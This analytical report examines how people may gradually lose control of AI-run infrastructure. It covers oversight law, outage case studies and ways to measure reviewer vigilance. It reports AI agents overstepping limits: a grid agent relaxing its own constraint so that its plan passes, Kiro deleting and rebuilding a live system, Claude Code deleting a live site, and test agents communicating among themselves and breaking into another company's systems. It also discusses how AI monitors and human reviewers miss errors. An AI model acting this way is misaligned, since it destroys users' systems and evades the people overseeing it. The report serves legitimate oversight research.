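Limits usually apply to single actions, such as opening a switch or changing a setting, but an agent receives a goal and works out the actions itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent interprets the goal, gathers information, decides what problem to solve, picks its tools, carries out the plan, negotiates with other parties, and remembers what worked. They argue that today's permissions don't cover this cycle, because each permission applies to one action while the agent pursues its goal across all the steps.

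For example, suppose the city's two lines are carrying 470 megawatts. The agent wants to take line A out for repairs and use a spare line, C, in its place. The city has two lines both before and after the change, so both arrangements pass the N-1 test. But if the agent disconnects A before it connects C, the city depends on line B alone for several minutes. A program that checked only the final arrangement would miss this. Engineers can fix this by having the program check every step in between.

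The problem is worse if the agent can't find an acceptable plan. On a hot day the city might need 520 megawatts, which is more than the N-1 rule allows. An agent meant to keep the city supplied might drop the requirement to survive a line failure and solve the easier problem that remains. Its plan would then pass a check against that easier problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that people can detect when an ordinary controller breaks a limit because the limit hasn't moved. An agent that relaxes the limit also changes the standard used to check its plan.

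The separate program in the city example would block this plan, as long as the agent couldn't edit the limits. A person would then have to choose between accepting more risk and cutting off some customers. Zhang and colleagues also propose that people agree in advance on which limits may be relaxed, and by how much.

In other cases, every step and every intermediate arrangement is safe, but the combined effect is not. An agent might be allowed to use up to 1% of a reservoir's capacity each day to generate power. If it used the full 1% on each of 90 dry summer days, it would use 90% of the water that the operators were saving for winter without ever exceeding its daily limit. Similarly, two grid companies' agents could each reserve the same 50-megawatt battery for emergencies. The companies' records would show a total of 100 megawatts of backup, but only 50 would exist.

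Each problem can be solved once somebody has anticipated it. The reservoir needs a seasonal limit, and the battery needs a shared register of promises. Zhang and colleagues propose authorising goals instead of actions, by specifying which problems an agent may solve, which limits it may relax, what bounds apply throughout its plan, and how much it may promise to others. This is still control by limits, so their framework strengthens that approach as much as it criticises it. People still have to foresee an unwanted sequence of actions before they can forbid it.

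Zhang and colleagues present the failure modes they describe as predictions, and the few existing prototypes of such agents run on simulators. Their claim that an agent is ineffective unless it handles the whole cycle seems too strong, since NVIDIA's agents only diagnose faults and recommend fixes, and engineers apparently still find them useful. If delegating part of the cycle is useful, operators can keep some steps for themselves, including deciding what to do when no plan satisfies every limit.

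### When AI does the checking

In the test of dangerous commands, Anthropic's AI checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), and it didn't get worse as sessions grew longer. People caught less than a sixth as many. This is a strong argument for using AI to check AI, although Anthropic sells the product and the test covered coding rather than infrastructure.

Dai and colleagues nevertheless call "AI checks AI" a weak safeguard. They were writing about hospitals, but their reason applies more widely. A second model often learns from the same data as the first, so the two may miss the same errors, just as two human reviewers may if they rely on the same summary.

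Dai and colleagues would instead put the safeguard outside the language model, in statistical monitoring and fixed decision rules. This suits the grid well, because a conventional calculation can predict whether a line will overheat. Whether the operators would approve of emptying the reservoir cannot be calculated this way. An AI checker may be the best tool available for that kind of question, but people would need a way to find out what it had missed. They would also need to control the checker's instructions, or they would have delegated setting the limits as well as making the decisions.

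### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The duty applies to "high-risk" AI systems. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk and the level of autonomy. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

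- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so the law is broadly compatible with control by limits. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that a separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

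Much of the AI in infrastructure will probably fall outside this duty. In electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure, an AI system is high-risk only if it is intended to be used as a safety component. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition of a safety component, which now covers systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property and systems whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems used solely to improve performance or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

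The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from draft guidelines. An AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, but one that optimises a network or predicts its load is not. By that standard, Google's scheduler would probably not be high-risk. The Commission accepts that bad forecasts of grid imbalances could affect the grid's stability and the electricity supply, but it also excludes a system that makes them, because the link between the system and the harm isn't direct. That is a narrow view for networks where one system's output becomes another's input.

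The boundary between the two lists isn't always clear. A system that detects unusual patterns in grid data is on the high-risk list if it supports decisions about critical functions, but a very similar system is on the other list if an operator checks what it finds. The controller in the city example is also hard to classify. Its provider could describe it as a way to save money and treat the separate checking program as the safety component, but the controller would also count as a safety component if its failure could still endanger people.

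For electricity, the draft guidelines cover only companies that a national government has designated as critical, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. The School reports that researchers and companies often criticise this definition as too narrow. It expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The EU said it delayed them mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. A system already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private grid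 company could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it for years without having to meet these duties. If retraining a learned controller counts as a significant change, however, the exemption would end when the company first retrained it.

The amendments also weakened a more general duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

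### Complying without effective control

Imagine a supervisor at a grid company in 2028 who oversees a high-risk AI controller. She has taken the training course, and a notice on her screen warns her about relying too much on AI. The screen explains each of the controller's proposals, and she can reject any of them. She approves 300 a night, most within two seconds, and can't remember the last one she rejected. Her stop button safely switches the grid to a simple backup schedule, but that schedule is so expensive to run that she would need to be almost certain of a fault before pressing the button.

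She has everything on Article 14's list. The article doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee or set a minimum share of errors that she must catch. It does require oversight to be effective, so a regulator could argue that hers isn't, but would need a way to prove it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with this requirement. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but would have to give the supervisor some dangerous proposals to find out whether she would notice them.

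Even a perfectly alert supervisor might lack control in the broader sense. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights while a system does what its provider intended. It doesn't require that anyone be able to give the system a different purpose. The grid company could comply with the whole article and still be stuck with an old goal, like the cloud company that found its scheduler too expensive to retrain.

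## What do outages and accidents show about slow loss of control?

Slow loss of control is hard to study directly because it can happen without an accident for anyone to investigate. For example, a grid company could comply with every rule but be unable to change its controller's goal. Safety researchers have a similar problem, because they suspect that many disasters begin years before anything breaks, but they usually get to examine an organisation only after the disaster. Their theories and the official reports on large outages are the nearest thing to field evidence on whether people can gradually lose control of a network that seems to work.

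### Theories of drift

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that most jobs leave people some choice about how to do them. Managers push for lower costs, workers look for easier methods, and both keep the shortcuts that cause no trouble. Over time this moves the work closer to the limit of what is safe. Managers can tell from the accounts when they are close to bankruptcy, but they have no similar measure of how close they are to an accident.

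Backup protections make it harder to see how close a system is to an accident. Suppose a plant has one dangerous fault a month and three independent protections, each of which fails one time in ten. All three fail together one time in 1,000, so the plant has an accident about once in 83 years. If staff let one protection stop working, accidents happen about once in eight years, but the plant still has a 55% chance of getting through the next five years without one. Managers who counted accidents would probably see no reason to spend money on restoring the missing protection.

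The safety researcher Sidney Dekker developed the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his examples is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board. The threads that held a large screw in the plane's tail had worn away for lack of grease. Mechanics had once greased such screws about every 300 flight hours, but by 1996 the interval was about 2,550. It had grown in several steps, and each new interval looked only modestly longer than the last.

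Hindsight weakens this kind of explanation. An investigator who starts from a crash can nearly always find a series of small compromises leading up to it. But airlines often lengthen maintenance intervals, usually after studying the risk, and most of those planes don't crash. To show that drift causes accidents, researchers would also need to study organisations that made similar compromises and had no accident, and far fewer people write reports about those.

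The American engineer Nancy Leveson's theory is easier to apply to a network. She treats an accident as a failure of control, in which whoever or whatever was supposed to keep the system within safe limits didn't. A broken part can cause this, but a system can also leave its safe limits when every part does exactly what its designers intended.

### Leveson's method applied to AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used Leveson's method to work out how people might lose control of systems that contain AI. The method has four steps, which a cloud company could follow like this:

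1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. The loss might be a hospital cut off from its records, and the condition might be every copy of its service sitting in one row of racks.
2. Draw a diagram of who can give commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. List the ways each command could be unsafe. If the command is to switch off a faulty scheduler, an engineer might never give it, give it when the scheduler is healthy, give it too late, or switch the scheduler back on too soon.
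4. Work backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes.

Barrett and colleagues looked for causes specific to AI by starting with the simplest possible diagram of a person supervising a system that contains an AI. For each component, they asked how an advanced AI could make it fail.

| Component | Some of the possible failures |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's rules for acting | The rules are missing or outdated; the supervisor is too slow; the organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off; it relaxes the rules after a lucky period without accidents |
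| The supervisor's understanding of the system | The supervisor misjudges the AI's goals or abilities, or doesn't notice that conditions have changed |
| The supervised system | The AI ignores commands, either because it has other goals or because it judges that obeying would cause harm |
| The links between them | Commands or readings arrive late, arrive wrong or don't arrive |

Dependence and relaxed rules are similar to what the argument for gradual loss of control describes. In the worked example, an imaginary intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats for signs of a bomb plot. The supervisors could come to rely on the agent so heavily that they keep using its output after it makes mistakes and never fix the underlying problem.

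These factors come from reasoning about a diagram, so they show how people could lose control but not how often they do. Barrett and colleagues don't claim the list is complete. They left out harm from several systems interacting and AI systems that act as controllers themselves, both of which are central to infrastructure. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about real failures.

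Barrett and colleagues also cite Leveson's warning that controls often decay because nothing has gone wrong for a while, or because people's understanding of a system falls behind changes in it. Several weaknesses build up until an event exposes them together. Investigators then tend to fix whatever set off the accident, when they should ask why the organisation let its controls decay.

### The 2003 blackout

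On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio. The company's alarm software froze shortly after 2:14 p.m., and the control room had no system to warn operators that the alarms had failed. The operators heard no alarms, so they believed the grid was in good order.

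At 2:41 the computer running the alarms failed. The frozen software moved automatically to a backup computer, which failed 13 minutes later. Both computers automatically paged the company's IT staff, who restarted the main one by 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem. They didn't check with the control room, where the alarms still weren't working. The pens on the scrolling paper wall charts were drawing flat lines, but the task force found no sign that any operator noticed.

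Meanwhile, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. The first was carrying only 44% of its safe load. Other companies phoned to ask about problems they had noticed, but an operator dismissed one of these calls because it didn't match the information on FirstEnergy's screens. The control room first told the IT staff about the alarms at 3:42. By then, the operators' understanding of the grid had been wrong for up to 88 minutes. The grid began to collapse across the region soon after 4 p.m.

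The operators had the authority to cut off some customers to protect everyone else, but they didn't use it because they didn't know there was an emergency. According to the task force's simulations, cutting off customers around Cleveland before 3:41 would have kept a fourth major line in service. The loss of that line set off the wider collapse. Wiener described a very similar situation in 1960, in which an operator has a working off switch but no way of knowing when to press it.

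The causes began long before that afternoon. Trees had been growing towards the lines for years, and under one line the task force found evidence of a 14-year-old tree. The alarm software had failed before, though in a different way, and its last major update was in 1998. FirstEnergy had never done the studies that would have shown how vulnerable the Cleveland area was. Operators had handled heavier demand without trouble earlier that summer, and Rasmussen thought this sort of success would hide the edge of safe operation.

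After the blackout, the task force asked for mandatory reliability rules with penalties, and in 2005 Congress passed a law making such rules enforceable. The US and Canadian governments also followed up on the recommendations. *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004), an announcement from a year after the blackout, describes progress and major remaining challenges.

But a large outage does not always lead people to fix the problems it reveals. Earlier blackouts should have prompted the same repairs, since the task force found that their causes were "strikingly similar", according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). The industry's reliability council had no effective way to track whether anyone carried out the recommendations made after each blackout.

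### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The official account starts at 2:32 p.m., when a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to the S&P 500 share index. An LSE blog post quotes the official description of the selling program, which was set to sell an amount each minute equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price.

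That rule makes sense if heavy trading means that plenty of people want to buy, but that afternoon it didn't. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* explains that high-frequency traders, whose programs often hold an investment for less than a second, bought the fund's contracts and then sold them, often to one another. The fund's program counted this reselling as trading, so it sold faster.

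A simplified calculation gives an idea of the effect. Let B be ordinary trading per minute, s the number of contracts the fund sells per minute, and k the number of times each of those contracts changes hands, including the first sale. The program settles at the rate where

s = 0.09 × (B + k × s), or s = 0.09 × B / (1 − 0.09 × k)

If B is 10,000 and nobody resells the fund's contracts (k = 1), the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands six times, the program sells about 1,960 a minute, although no new buyer has appeared. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, the selling keeps accelerating and never reaches a steady rate.

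By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices steadied. The mistaken assumption had caused the damage within about 13 minutes, and a limit that people had set in advance ended the fall before anyone could have worked out the cause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising.

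The programs belonged to different firms, and each followed its own rules. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators, concluded that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe and to traders who spread the disruption from one market to others. No single firm could have seen the whole chain of events, which supports the idea that connected systems can become hard to control.

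Regulators approved a safeguard before they had finished explaining the crash of 6 May 2010, which lasted minutes. In June, they approved rules that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% in five minutes. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, an index kept by the futures regulator, dates the final findings to 30 September, nearly five months after the crash. Even an official reconstruction of a famous accident can miss part of the cause. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with market manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash.

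### Amazon's October 2025 outage

At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs in the northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, lost the ability to find a database called DynamoDB. Programs find an online service by looking up its name in a directory, the Domain Name System, which gives them its network address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how Amazon's own automation erased the entry. One program, the planner, regularly wrote a new list of addresses. Three independent copies of another program, the enactor, installed those lists. Then this happened:

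1. One enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and began to install it but ran into unusual delays.
2. The planner wrote many newer lists, and a second enactor installed the latest.
3. The delayed enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the latest list with its old one.
4. The second enactor cleaned up by deleting very old lists, including the one that was now in use.

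Each enactor had followed its program, but the directory entry was now empty and none of them could repair it. In Leveson's terms, the delayed enactor gave a normal command at the wrong time.

AWS's design relied on three separate copies and a check for newness to keep the directory correct. This worked until two copies happened to run at very different speeds. Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the directory by 2:25 a.m. AWS doesn't describe what its engineers believed beforehand or report how long the flaw had been there, so people outside the company can't tell how long the design had seemed safer than it was.

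The outage lasted about another 12 hours, mostly because other systems depended on the database. For example, the program that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with them. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once, but there were so many that connections expired before it could finish. The engineers had no set procedure for this and tried several remedies before limiting new work and restarting machines. Later, an automatic health check began to remove healthy equipment from service because some new servers hadn't yet received their network settings. Engineers had to switch off part of that automation too.

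Some of the dependencies would have been hard to guess from outside. The support site switched to another region as planned, but customers still couldn't open support cases because a program that looked up their accounts was returning invalid answers. Some customers around the world couldn't use their usual credentials to run queries in Redshift, a data-analysis service, because a flaw made it look up their details in northern Virginia.

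Afterwards, AWS disabled the planner and enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw. It also planned to limit how much equipment a health check could remove at once, and to test the recovery of the program that manages the servers. The outage is good evidence of hidden dependence, but AWS's response counts against the idea that people can't withdraw automation, because AWS had called this automation crucial and could still turn it off.

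### Kiro and the deleted system

Unlike the programs in those three failures, Kiro is an AI agent, an Amazon tool that writes code and can make changes for its users. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had been involved in an AWS outage the previous December. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro carry out certain changes, and it chose to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and no second person had to approve the changes.

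Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service that helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

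The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. An engineer with the wrong permissions could have deleted the system by hand. But Amazon's statement doesn't mention the decision to delete and rebuild, and an engineer might well have looked for a less drastic fix. Overly broad permissions do more damage when an agent can choose any action they allow. Barrett and colleagues count granting an AI access as a command that can itself be unsafe.

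Whoever gave the engineer that role presumably thought it allowed less than it did. Neither account covers how long this had been the case. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, a sensible fix that reverses a small delegation.

The accounts also differ over a second incident. The Financial Times quoted a senior AWS employee who said there had been at least two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, Amazon also said the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the incident was purely internal.

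Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes outages in Amazon's shopping business in March. CNBC reported that an internal document afterwards listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a trend of incidents, but that somebody removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though one engineer's impression is weak evidence about a company of that size.

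The case in Nolan's headline is smaller but clearer, because the person responsible described it himself. Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. He thought it was deleting duplicates, but it was deleting the live site and years of course data because of a setup mistake on a new laptop. He recovered the data with Amazon's help and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes.

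### Authority without control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found ways to communicate with one another and eventually got into the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) uses the incident to argue that people will probably lose control gradually. Agents do well at narrow tasks, so people give them more tools and let them work for longer without supervision. Each step can be reasonable, but together they leave people with formal authority and without effective control.

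Fortunato also argues that regulators have the wrong focus, because the EU's AI Act mostly evaluates single models, much as regulators before the 2008 financial crisis examined single banks instead of the financial system. Liability law has a similar problem, because it depends on identifying one actor whose action caused the harm, and harm may come from thousands of interactions. The flash crash, which happened without any modern AI, illustrates both points.

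The distinction between authority and control is useful, but the July incident is an odd basis for it, since the agents got around limits that people had set and the result was sudden and conspicuous. FirstEnergy's operators are a better example because they kept all their legal powers, but those powers were almost useless for most of an afternoon.

### From sudden failures to silent drift

The four reconstructed cases are much better at showing how long people misunderstood a failure than how long the weakness behind it had existed.

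| Case | Time before people or a safeguard responded to the real problem | How long the weakness had existed | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | Up to 88 minutes | Years, in the case of the trees | Enforceable reliability rules |
| 2010 flash crash | 13 minutes, by an automatic pause | Unknown | Automatic pauses for single shares |
| October 2025 AWS outage | 50 minutes | Not published | Automation switched off until fixed |
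| December 2025 Kiro outage | Not published | Not published | Review by a second person |

For drift, the age of the weakness is the more important number, and only the blackout report contains much information about it. Two governments ordered that report, so it had unusual resources. AWS promises public reports only for failures with a broad and significant impact, so a problem the size of the Cost Explorer outage would probably never get one. A company that had slowly lost the ability to change its scheduler's goal wouldn't have to publish anything.

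An outage is also weak evidence about whether its owner has lost control, because well-run networks fail too. Suppose one network in five has drifted badly, and that serious outages occur in 30% of years on those networks and 20% of years on the others. After an outage, the chance that a network has drifted rises from 20% to about 27%. After a quiet year, it falls to about 18%. These rates are invented, but any two rates that are close together would also change the chance only slightly. If drifting networks had fewer outages than others, which the argument allows, an outage would be slightly reassuring.

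Outages reveal dependencies that nobody knew about. The biggest difficulty with using these four failures as evidence for gradual loss of control is that the argument is about problems nobody corrects, and people corrected something after each failure. Supporters of the argument could reply that other problems are still hidden. That could be true, but they could say the same if there were no hidden problems.

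However, repairs may not fix the underlying cause. The repeated blackouts before 2003 fit Leveson's warning that people fix an accident's trigger but leave the organisation unchanged. Some repairs add automation, as the automatic pauses in share trading did, which gives people another system to understand. An optimist can point out that the pauses work and both governments eventually acted on the 2003 blackout.

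In all four cases, people wanted the network to go back to what it had been doing before, and they managed it within minutes, hours or days. Nobody was trying to make it serve a different goal, so the cases don't test the most serious part of the argument, which is that people could lose the ability to change what the network is for. An operator could be very good at restoring a service and still be unable to change its purpose, and no outage report would show this.

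## What measurements would reveal the loss?

Companies usually judge a computing service by its uptime (the share of time it is available) and by the number of incidents their staff have to handle. Neither figure measures whether anyone could make the service do something different, so both can improve while people are losing control.

Suppose a network has 1,000 faults a year. Its controller repairs 900 without help, and staff repair the other 100, which the company reports as incidents. The controller then improves until it repairs 990. Reported incidents fall from 100 to 10, and customers get better service. But staff also get less practice, because they now make only 10 repairs a year.

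Accuracy scores also don't measure how much human review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A company that chose between them on accuracy alone could have to review about a third more work.

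### A measure for each condition of control

Each of Chin and colleagues' four conditions for control suggests something to measure, although some of the matches are loose.

| Condition | Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| People can change their goals | Time to change a goal across the system | Make a real change and time it until every site complies |
| The control loop works | Catch rate | Plant known faults and count how many staff reverse |
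| The control loop works | Share of staff who can explain a decision | Ask staff about randomly chosen decisions, without AI help |
| People can respond to whatever happens | Share of decisions that AI makes with write authority | Count changes in the system's logs, by type and by who approved them |
| The parts' goals fit the whole | Number of services relying on one controller | Map the dependencies, then switch the controller off in a trial |

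The time needed to change a goal runs from a manager's decision until every site reliably produces the new result. A cloud company that wanted to run flexible jobs when clean power is plentiful could measure how long it takes to retrain the scheduler, test it, install it everywhere and confirm that the jobs have moved. It should report the slowest site as well as the average. Its records of past changes would probably make it look more flexible than it is, because they leave out changes that managers dropped as too expensive. The company should also count those dropped changes.

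The nearest published measure is in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI developers that delegate their own research to AI agents. It proposes adding up the time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident at OpenAI, software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Changing a goal across a whole network would presumably take much longer than stopping one run.

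Review times measured in a quiet week can also understate how long review would take during an incident. People at Anthropic review about 50 flagged transcripts of AI activity a week, so an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to review at that pace. Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

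The share of decisions that AI makes with write authority indicates how much work people would have to take over if they withdrew that authority. A single total can mislead, because minor decisions can far outnumber important ones. AI already writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, so that figure has little room to rise. But over six months in 2026, the share of the company's AI research work that Claude "leads", doing most of a task from a high-level request, rose from under 1% to 26%. Somebody tracking only the code would have missed most of this change. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies also list the decisions they reserve for people and report every case in which an agent made one anyway.

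An AI system can also have a lot of influence with no write authority at all. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person whose reliance on an AI adviser grows with use. If ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, then

ε(next) = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

where η is how strongly each message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 2% and δ is 1%, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 2% of the time after one round, 40% after 30 rounds and about two-thirds of the time in the long run. A safety check at the start would find almost no influence.

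The model is a good reason to record each month how often staff accept an AI's recommendations, instead of certifying the system once as "advice only". However, Oberman calls the equation a caricature, and it comes with no data on real advisers. Following good advice two-thirds of the time may also be sensible.

### Can staff explain what the system did?

A company could pick 20 recent decisions at random and ask the engineers on duty why the controller made each one, without letting them consult an AI assistant. It could then change one detail of each case, ask the engineers what the controller would have done, and run the controller to check. The engineers would find it harder to bluff these predictions than their explanations. The sample should include some unusual decisions, because engineers may understand the routine ones but not those made during a storm, for example.

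Asking engineers whether they understand the system would be easier but much less reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that didn't show. People who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it.

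Better displays don't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident but weren't meaningfully more accurate. A company that surveyed its staff after installing such a display might well conclude that supervision had improved.

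### Which services depend on the same controller?

A company counting the services that rely on a controller has to include those that rely on it indirectly. If a controller runs three services and each of those supports ten different others, 33 services depend on it. Contracts would show only some of these links, and Amazon's October 2025 outage exposed several that customers could hardly have guessed. Traffic records can reveal some of them, and a trial shutdown can reveal more, though at some risk to customers.

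A high count isn't always dangerous, since fifty services can safely share a simple scheduler that engineers could replace in an afternoon. The count can also be misleadingly low, because two suppliers that look independent may use the same AI model.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

The override rate, or the share of a system's decisions that people reverse, is probably the easiest of these figures to collect, because the system records every reversal. If reviewers see every decision and reverse only wrong ones, then

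override rate = error rate × catch rate

Suppose the override rate at a grid company falls from 5% to 1%. The controller may have improved while its reviewers stayed alert, or it may have improved less while they stopped paying attention:

| | Before | After, with alert reviewers | After, with inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5.6% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 90% | 30% |
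| Override rate | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Uncaught errors, as a share of decisions | 0.56% | 0.11% | 2.3% |

With inattentive reviewers, about four times as many errors go uncaught as before, even though the controller makes fewer errors. If the controller makes 10,000 decisions a day, about 230 errors a day go uncaught, compared with 11 if the reviewers are alert. The company's override log would look the same in both cases.

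Microsoft's Azure agents can gain autonomy partly because people rarely override them, so reviewers who stopped looking would help an agent qualify for even less review. Microsoft also counts how often the system has to undo its changes, which should expose some of the errors that reviewers miss.

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a controller's errors as it improves and errors become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a bag or a sign of disease. It cites experiments in which people missed about 10% of targets when targets were common and 30% to 40% when they were rare. On average, people could tell rare targets from other objects about as well as common ones, but they were less willing to say they had found one. Professionals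 were affected about as much as beginners.

This shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Because targets were rare, they usually learned that nothing was there. A reviewer who approves hundreds of changes and sees that each one worked gets similar feedback.

Caruso and colleagues warn that the published average may be too high, since smaller studies reported bigger shifts. Searching a picture is also quite different from judging a change to a power grid. Their result makes the drop in catch rate plausible, but we can't use it to predict the size of the drop.

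The formula also assumes that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. A reviewer who rejected one proposal in 100 at random would have an override rate of 1% and a catch rate of 1%. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes of airport screening: spotting a real threat, missing one, stopping a harmless bag and letting a harmless bag through. A grid company could similarly separate good overrides from bad ones by having somebody re-examine a sample of them.

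### Planting known faults

To find out which explanation is right, the grid company could mix some deliberately faulty proposals in with the controller's and count how many of these its reviewers reject. If it plants ten, reviewers who catch 90% of faulty proposals should reject about nine, and reviewers who catch 30% should reject about three. The company could treat seven or more rejections as a sign that the reviewers are alert. If the true catch rate is either 90% or 30%, this rule is wrong about 1% of the time.

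Ten planted faults are enough to distinguish the two explanations, which imply very different catch rates, but too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers reject three of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Dividing the 1% override rate by these figures gives an error rate between 1.5% and 15%. If reviewers reject 30 of 100, the catch rate is probably between 21% and 40%, and the error rate between 2.5% and 4.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, the company would need to plant about 200 faults before the fall and another 200 after it.

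Planting more errors makes the test more precise, but it can change the behaviour being measured. If 10,000 proposals a week include 110 real errors, planting 200 more would nearly triple the share of faulty proposals, from 1.1% to 3%. Errors would then seem more common, and reviewers might check more carefully.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones throughout the task. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit went mainly to the kind planted more often. A company that planted faults for one month a year might therefore measure an unusually good month. Planting ten a week all year would disturb the work less, but collecting 200 results would take 20 weeks.

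The extra vigilance is welcome, but planting faults isn't always the best way to get it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases improved detection no more than having two people read each scan.

Airports have used planted faults for years. Software adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and at many EU airports, screeners who miss too many of these images have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport spotted 88% of the images. But 51 of the airport's screeners rated a sample and judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, so screeners may partly be learning to recognise fakes.

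*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate for baggage screeners as high as 95%. That figure comes from a different setting, so it doesn't contradict the 88%, but the gap makes a good score on planted images less reassuring. A grid company could make its test harder to recognise by basing planted faults on its controller's real mistakes, but it couldn't plant a kind of fault that nobody had thought of.

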